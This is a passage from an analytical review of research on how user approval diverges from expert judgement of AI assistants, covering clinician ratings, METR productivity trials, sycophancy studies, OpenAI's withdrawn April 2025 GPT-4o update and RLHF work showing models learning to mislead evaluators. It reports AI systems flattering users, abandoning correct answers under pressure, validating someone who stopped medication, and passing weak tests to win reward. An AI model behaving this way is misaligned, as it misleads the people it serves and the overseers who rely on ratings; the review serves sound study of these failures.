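Users are dissatisfied with 67% of the six unsafe conversations but 23% of the safe ones. Even so, the correlation between user dissatisfaction and unsafe conversations is only 0.23, and it would have risen only to 0.43 if users had been dissatisfied with all six.

Inconsistent ratings weaken correlations too. The usual formula is:

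observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

Only one clinician rated each conversation in Google's trial. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* reports a reliability of 0.27 for mental-health experts' ratings. If a single clinician's ratings in Google's trial were about as reliable, a true correlation of 0.5 between user and clinician ratings would appear as 0.26 at most, even if the user ratings were perfectly reliable.

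These problems don't fully explain the result. Clinicians rated about a quarter of the structured conversations neutral or poor for how completely they gathered information, so users had plenty of chances to notice a difference there. The result is decent evidence that a user's rating is a poor predictor of a clinician's rating of the same conversation. It's much weaker evidence that the two ratings are independent, particularly for safety.

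A developer choosing between these two versions would have picked the structured one using either the users' or the clinicians' ratings. But low user ratings would not be a reliable way to find the few unsafe conversations. Clinicians rated five structured conversations as complete and well fitted to the patient but not fully safe or appropriate. All five came from the version with shorter replies. This may be chance, but it would be worth checking in a larger sample.

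### Physicians and laypeople on the same replies

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), another small study, compared how five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same medical replies. The laypeople did not use the assistants themselves. Instead, the researchers took 30 questions from a public forum where people ask doctors for advice, and got a short answer to each from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every participant rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

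| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: gives clear steps | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

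Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians as clearly separating the models, and the laypeople as rating them all favourably with little difference. This is right for trust, where the laypeople's average ratings of the models differed by only 0.15 points. But their ratings of whether a reply gave clear steps differed by 0.71 points, more than the physicians' ratings of accuracy, and ranked the models in the same order. Their ratings of ease of understanding ranked the models in the opposite order. So the laypeople did notice differences, but these barely affected their trust.

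Laypeople tended to trust individual replies from ChatGPT and Gemini more when physicians rated those replies as more logically consistent (correlations of 0.50 and 0.45). This suggests that laypeople could judge consistency, which often takes no medical knowledge. Their trust also rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings for Gemini (0.47), but hardly at all for ChatGPT (0.03) or Claude (0.12).

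ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, with correlations of about −0.37 for both accuracy and completeness. A developer might therefore choose answers that patients struggle to read if they asked only physicians, or remove the details that made the answers correct if they asked only patients.

There is reason for some caution about these correlations. The paper reports 45 of them, each based on 30 questions. Eight passed the usual significance threshold. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of the eight are probably real, but it isn't clear which. The laypeople were about 25 years old on average and nearly all in Europe. The researchers also capped Claude's replies at 300 tokens (very roughly 225 words), which may have made them less complete.

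The physicians didn't agree closely with each other either. The average of the five physicians' ratings had a reliability of 0.49, which corresponds to about 0.16 for a single physician. That makes Google's use of one clinician per conversation look like a more serious weakness, although its clinicians had a different task and a more detailed rubric.

### Does a reply need to match the user's expertise?

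If experts and novices want different things from a reply, an assistant could adjust its level to the person asking. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations from June 2024. They used a version of GPT-4 to rate both the user and the assistant in each conversation on a five-step scale from novice to expert. GPT-4 also estimated the user's satisfaction, from −100 to 100, using clues in the text.

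It labelled 64% of the users as novices and fewer than 2% as experts, but placed 77% of the assistant's replies in the top two levels. Estimated satisfaction was higher with expert-level replies, whatever the user's level. Satisfaction dropped when the user seemed to know more than the assistant, and became negative once the gap reached one step. The gap mattered mainly for complex tasks, where its correlation with satisfaction was −0.29, compared with −0.04 for simple tasks.

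Users did write more when the assistant's level of expertise was close to their own. Palta and colleagues treat this as engagement and suggest that assistants should balance expertise with matching the user's level. But people also write more when they have to explain themselves again, so longer conversations aren't necessarily better.

Users in this study did not report their own satisfaction, and nobody checked whether the replies were true. GPT-4 judged the assistant's expertise from signs such as specialised terms and cited sources, which a wrong answer can also contain. The finding that novices were satisfied with expert-level replies is therefore partly about replies that sounded expert.

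The labels are rough. Three of the researchers checked samples and agreed with GPT-4 at least 70% of the time, but only after reducing the five levels to three, because people found the finer distinctions too hard. GPT-4 labelled 17% of the assistant's replies as novice but only 5% as beginner or intermediate, likely because many "novice" replies were refusals or failures. If so, part of the link between low expertise and dissatisfaction is that people dislike getting no answer. Palta and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and that an experiment would have to vary the assistant's level to test whether it causes satisfaction.

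### Experts who misjudged their own speed

Experts who use an assistant for their own work can judge both whether it felt helpful and whether its output was correct, but they may still be wrong about the outcome. The clearest example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It ran a randomised trial with 16 software developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

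The developers worked on large, established projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of the time. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and were paid $150 an hour.

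Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). On a task that would have taken an hour without AI, a typical developer therefore spent about 71 minutes but believed AI had cut it to 48. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

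The developers' own records of how long each task took contradicted their overall impression. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI lets researchers make that comparison across many tasks.

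Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also found that the work took less effort, which may have made it feel faster if people judge speed partly by effort. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain the gap between believed and measured speed.

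The 19% slowdown applies to a narrow situation. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had high standards and often unwritten rules that the AI didn't know. Becker and colleagues say that someone working on a small new project or unfamiliar code might well have saved time. The evidence that people can misjudge their own speed should apply more widely, though it comes from the same 16 people.

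### Why the experiment became harder to run

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, but METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by then, and that its estimates understate the speedup.

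Its main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI saves 20% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the trial will find no saving.

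The lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably put some people off as well. Others left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

METR's explanation is plausible, but it depends on developers' expectations, which proved unreliable in the first trial. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. If they were still misjudging where AI helps, the missing tasks would bias the estimate less than METR supposes. METR accepts that its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

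Surveys avoid these recruitment problems but bring back the original one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. It asked about value because speed can mislead when people take on different work. A researcher might save days building an interactive dashboard that they wouldn't have bothered with before, but that doesn't help much if nobody needed it. METR's *Featured Research* page reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times as much value, but says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

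Informal polls at the AI company Anthropic produced even larger claims. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026, considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. This is a different measure from employees' speed, so the gap between 2 and 12 doesn't show how far the employees were wrong.

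METR is considering other designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks they want to use AI for, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Having each developer work either with or without AI throughout would have the same advantage, but more people would probably refuse to join. Trials of health assistants may also have trouble recruiting if patients become unwilling to go without one. Google's trial avoided this problem by giving everyone an assistant, so it can't show whether a printed list of questions would have prepared people just as well.

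## When do people rate a pleasant answer above an accurate one?

In Google's trial, users' ratings of conversations poorly predicted clinicians' ratings. Users may share a preference for replies that agree with them, and collecting more ratings would not average out that bias. Researchers have looked for it in raters' past choices and in experiments with assistants that agree with people to different degrees.

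### Early evidence from raters' choices

The first systematic search came from researchers at Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used this model to predict the choices:

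P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature than reply B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, which the researchers estimated from the choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in strength. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data (72%).

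No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Being truthful also helped. Raters apparently liked both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

So the researchers also tested what happens when the user is wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and produced three replies to each: a correction alone, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the mistake. The agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was far more persuasive than a typical wrong answer.

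The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a misconception above replies that corrected it without explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that included an explanation above the agreeing replies. But for the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated most plausible, the reward model still scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time.

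Five crowdworkers also compared each agreeing reply with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's belief, so they had no stake in it. They also had no internet access, so they had to rely on what they knew and on which reply sounded more convincing.

Assistants of the time readily backed down when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 said it had made a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%, often when the first answer had been right.

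### How many raters have to check?

A made-up example shows how a wrong reply can win even if nobody prefers wrong replies as such. Suppose that raters compare an accurate reply with an agreeable one that is wrong. Everyone who checks the facts picks the accurate reply. Of those who don't check, 70% pick the agreeable reply because it reads better. If *c* is the share of raters who check, then:

share of votes for the wrong reply = 0.7 × (1 − *c*)

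| Raters who check | Votes for the wrong reply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 29% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% |

If 70% of the raters who don't check prefer the wrong reply, it wins a majority whenever fewer than about 29% of raters check (1 − 0.5/0.7). This threshold falls to 17% if only 60% of non-checkers prefer the wrong reply, and rises to 44% if 90% do. Checkers can also make mistakes. If one in ten still picks the wrong reply, the threshold in the 70% case rises from 29% to 33%.

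Below the threshold, adding raters to a majority vote makes the wrong reply more likely to win. When 20% of raters check, a panel of five picks the wrong reply about 61% of the time, and a panel of 101 picks it about 89% of the time.

The share of raters who check an answer probably varies a lot by subject. Almost anyone can notice the wrong capital of France, but a hurried rater is unlikely to look up a drug interaction. Agreeable but wrong answers should therefore get their highest ratings on the questions where people most need help. This would also explain why the crowdworkers did worse on harder misconceptions, if fewer of them already knew the answer.

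### How strong is the pull towards agreement?

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked whether raters favour agreement in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they separated sycophancy from justified agreement by having an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it, from a strong challenge to outright validation. On test examples, the grader matched people's judgements about 92% of the time.

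They applied it to three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website where people compare models, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries.

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap (more − less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
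| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Raters do prefer agreement, but the preference is fairly weak and much of it is harmless. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation, that raters teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement, is not well supported. Meta trains assistants on data like this, so it has some stake in the answer, but the result fits the modest effects in the 2023 study.

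Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception. When its users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. The gap also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

One possible reason is that Arena voters were judging replies to their own messages, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were paid to act as users. But the two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so they may differ in length and polish as well as in how much they agree with the user. An experiment can separate these explanations better than old votes.

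### The assistant that stood its ground

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its hidden instructions. They told the objective version to put accuracy first, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version had to affirm first and raise concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic version had to agree, and back down whenever the user objected. The baseline had no added instructions.

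The researchers first ran all four through standard tests:

| Test result | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions answered correctly, with no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly argued for another answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Told both sides of the same dispute that they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
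| Gave warmer feedback on work after "I really like" it | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

The first two rows come from different sets of questions, so only the differences within a row are meaningful. All four versions had about the same level of knowledge, but some abandoned correct answers far more readily than others. The baseline was already quite sycophantic, and it was the most likely to praise work more warmly after the user said they liked it.

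In the first user study, 200 people each used one version of the assistant to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After adjustment for other differences, the objective version scored significantly lower than all three others on respect and satisfaction, and significantly lower than the baseline on trust.

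Naveed and Fain found that the instructions that made an assistant hold on to correct answers also made it less pleasant to talk to. They acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The ratings don't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and the participants never saw the results of the accuracy tests.

Extra flattery also did not clearly improve ratings. After adjustment, the strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points above the baseline on respect and 0.12 points below it on satisfaction, and neither difference was significant. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage. But there may have been little room for improvement, because ratings were already well above 4 and the baseline already agreed with people a great deal.

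People changed their rating of a policy in about 37% of discussions with either version. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, but the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Becoming less sure about a contested policy after hearing counterarguments may be reasonable, but people probably don't enjoy it.

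In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got at least two rounds of feedback from one version and revised the emails themselves. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, while the other groups added 7 to 9. An AI grader then marked the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback.

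Every group improved, by 0.24 to 0.34 points, and the final emails were equally good after adjustment for the first drafts. The objective version's estimated advantage over the baseline was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The more critical feedback therefore led to more rewriting but no detectable gain in quality. The emails were easy to write, and a short complaint about headphones may leave little room for criticism to help.

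### When novices don't notice

Harder tasks can reveal the harm in an assistant agreeing with its users. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) describes a study in which 24 students were asked to fix two faulty machine-learning programs. The students knew the basic concepts but were new to this kind of work. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as training data with ten examples of one category for every example of the other.

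Each student used two chatbots built on GPT-4.1, one per program. A separate model identified any misunderstanding in the student's messages. One chatbot then supported the misunderstanding, and the other corrected it. The researchers wanted the two to behave alike when the student had made no mistake.

The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot and corrected fewer of their misconceptions. When they brought a misconception to the sycophantic chatbot, they ended up relying on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two equally on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

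The students rated the chatbots equally, so they didn't prefer the inaccurate one. For a developer who relies on ratings, a tie is nearly as bad as a preference for the inaccurate chatbot, because it gives no reason to release the better version. Twenty-four people are too few to rule out a moderate difference in ratings. Unusually, the chatbots also had information about the planted errors, so one of them could correct misunderstandings more reliably than an ordinary assistant might.

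### Advice about other people

Unlike a fix to a faulty program, advice about a quarrel with a sister has no score to show whether it worked, and people who ask for it usually have a view of who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by testing how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

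The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. This figure measures how often the models disagreed with the forum, whose verdicts may reflect American norms and aren't always right.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how this agreement affects users. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat.

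| Change with the agreeing reply | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers the first experiment and the live chat. In both, participants rated the agreeing assistant's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also described it as "objective" or "fair" about as often as people described the other assistant that way, so they don't seem to have knowingly chosen comfort over honesty.

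However, the live chat compared two extremes. One assistant agreed with the user. According to the preprint, the researchers told the other to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would prefer almost any other response. The conflicts were real, and nobody had established who was at fault, so the agreeing assistant may sometimes have been right.

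Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their five studies, with 3,075 people, included a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Some of the studies also included a challenging assistant that questioned the user's views. All the assistants had the same instructions on tone and ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery.

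In the choice experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of the three assistants, which were unlabelled and presented in random order. When asked which one they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, well above the 33% expected by chance, though nearly half chose one of the other two.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and they often found it the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

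Another of the studies found the same split in ratings. It randomly gave 391 people either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would have given the higher rating about 70% of the time for making them feel valued, and 65% for emotional support. For practical advice and new perspectives, the figure would be 52%, which is hardly different from a coin toss. (These percentages convert the published effect sizes and assume bell-shaped ratings.)

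A developer would therefore see a strong preference when asking only which assistant people liked, but none when asking about useful information. Neither question would show whether the advice was good. The neutral assistant may also have been at a disadvantage, because a second model rewrote its replies to remove any affirming language, which could have made them sound flat.

### Does the appeal wear off?

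Kuang and colleagues had usability evaluators work with two assistants over five sessions, and ratings of the weaker one fell as people noticed its mistakes. The longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues found no similar drop for flattery. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the three assistants or, in a control group, used none. The topics involved doubtful decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

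People who talked to the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than people who talked to the neutral one did. They also felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster. An evaluator can see that a suggestion about a website is wrong, but someone who is told they were right to end a friendship may never get comparable evidence about whether that was true.

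By the end, the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group also felt nearly as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. The difference in satisfaction is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow or fade.

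In an additional experiment, 1,099 people had one conversation with an assistant. The sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral assistant did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But part of the effect in their live chat may have come from the assistant that condemned people, rather than from the one that agreed with them.

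### A warm reply can still be a correction

Tone and content are separate, although many studies change both at once. Suppose that someone with a bad cold plans to take some leftover antibiotics:

| | Corrects the mistake | Agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "You poor thing. Antibiotics won't help with a cold, though, so it's best not to take them." | "You poor thing. Good idea, those should sort you out." |
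| Cool | "Antibiotics do not work on colds." | "Yes, antibiotics will help." |

Both replies in the right-hand column, including the curt one, are sycophantic if the assistant gives them to please the user. The warm correction isn't sycophantic, even though it is as kind as the warm reply that agrees.

Naveed and Fain mostly compared opposite corners of this table, where the versions differ in both agreement and tone. They told the objective version to be respectful but skip unnecessary praise, and told both sycophantic versions to be warm. They acknowledge that the low ratings could be a reaction to disagreement, to how the assistant expressed it, or to both.

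In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants read a reply that either agreed or disagreed with them, written either in the voice of a close friend or in a more machine-like style. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

But style did affect approval. If the regression coefficients in the 2025 preprint follow the usual coding, people given machine-like replies rated their likelihood of using the assistant again 0.83 points higher, on a seven-point scale, when it agreed with them than when it disagreed. With friendly replies, the difference was only about 0.26 points. For trust in the assistant's moral character, the difference fell from 0.61 points to roughly zero. These estimates suggest that people may accept hearing that they were wrong more easily from an assistant that sounds friendly, though the estimates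 are imprecise and Cheng and colleagues call the effects of style relatively modest.

The results of Bo and colleagues fit this. They designed their two chatbots to be similar in sentiment. In an illustration in their paper, the one that corrects misconceptions says "Great idea" before pointing them out. The students rated this chatbot as highly as the one that misled them. Adding agreement to warmth may not help. Naveed and Fain say that more agreement doesn't always bring more trust, and that the effect depends on the task and on how the assistant expresses its agreement. They cite several studies, including Yuan Sun and Ting Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026). In their own first study, average trust was higher for the baseline than for either version they had told to flatter.

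Tone can't fully explain why people prefer pleasant answers. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their assistants identical instructions on tone, and a majority of participants still chose the assistant that agreed with them.

It may also be difficult to train a model to be warm without changing what it tells people. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher studied this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). According to a summary by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, such training can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who asks only for a kinder tone could therefore get an assistant that tells the person with the cold to take the antibiotics.

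## What happens when approval is used to train or release an assistant?

Laboratory studies show what people prefer when given a choice. Companies can also train assistants on users' approval or treat it as a reason to release a new version. The best-documented case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and OpenAI had already released several updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new version went through:

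1. In offline evaluations, staff ran the model on stored questions about maths and coding, and also tested its chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
2. In spot checks, experienced model designers talked to the model at length and judged whether its replies felt helpful and respectful. Staff called these "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations covered mostly people who want to do harm, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result could block a release. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress.
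4. Red teamers inside and outside the company attacked the most advanced models and risky new products.
5. In a small A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to some users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of newer data, users' feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward during reinforcement learning.

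The offline results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the concerns of a few testers against the favourable results and decided to release the new version.

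The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one user report collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a person said they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

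In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' "vibe checks". In hindsight he is right. But the testers' comment that the update felt "slightly off" is hard to act on, and they may have said the same about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happened.

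The A/B test was also a poor way to catch flattery, because it counted thumbs-up clicks and training had already rewarded the model for replies that earn them. A version that had learned to flatter people should do well in both training and the test. An independent check would have needed to measure something else, such as whether the assistant still corrected people who were wrong.

### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

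OpenAI is a reliable source on what it did. It added the new reward, had no release test for sycophancy, and launched the update despite its testers' doubts. It is less certain why the model changed. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem. It believes that they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks "likely" made the problem worse. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

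OpenAI could settle whether the thumbs-up reward was the cause by training the same model without it and comparing the two versions, but it has not published such a comparison. Georgetown Law still presents the reward as the cause, saying that the system learned to give replies that would please the customer immediately. That may well be right, but the evidence it cites is mostly OpenAI's own cautious account.

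OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks, announce even subtle updates and sometimes offer a test version to volunteers first. Volunteers could help if OpenAI asks them what went wrong, but if it only asks whether they like the new version, their answers may well mislead it as the A/B results did.

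Georgetown Law noted that, by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. When it launched GPT-5 that August, OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke flattery had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and other tests have had less favourable results. For example, Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini in 2026 and found that it was already quite sycophantic without added instructions.

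The GPT-5 launch also showed how hard it can be to take away a model that people like. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and many users protested that the new model felt cold. Some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026, and users protested again.

The protests don't show that people wanted the sycophantic April version, since OpenAI had already withdrawn it. People may have missed a familiar style, or a model that suited their work. The protesters were also a self-selected group. Still, a company that has released a very agreeable assistant may lose customers if it makes the assistant less agreeable.

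### How much weight on approval is too much?

A made-up example shows how approval can change what training favours. Suppose that a user shows an assistant a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. The developer combines the two scores, giving approval a share *w* of the weight:

reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

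| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply gets the higher reward once approval has more than 40% of the weight. In general, the threshold is the quality gap divided by the sum of the quality and approval gaps, which here is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3). Below it, adding approval to the reward does no harm in this example, which may be why such a change can look safe in testing.

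Changes that are harmless separately can together make an assistant favour flattery. Suppose quality has a weight of 1 and the developer adds thumbs-up clicks with a weight of 0.4. Approval then makes up 29% of the total weight, and the candid reply still scores higher. If another team adds a second signal that favours agreeable replies, also with a weight of 0.4, approval's share rises to 44% and the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI's account of its update would fit this pattern, though the company hasn't published the weights.

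The example also assumes the quality score is right. If raters miss half of what is wrong with the flattering reply, they give it 0.7 for quality, and the tipping point falls from 40% to 25%. If the people who judge quality can't see the faults, a developer can therefore reward flattery by accident, even without counting thumbs-ups.

### When training makes errors harder to see

Raters may get worse at seeing those faults as training goes on. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgements of the same models before and after RLHF. They used two tasks:

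- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so most people couldn't have read one in full.
- In the programming task, a model wrote a short program. Students experienced in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it on test cases of their own.

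For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that the students relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

| | Reading, reward from similar judgements | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
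|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that evaluators accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

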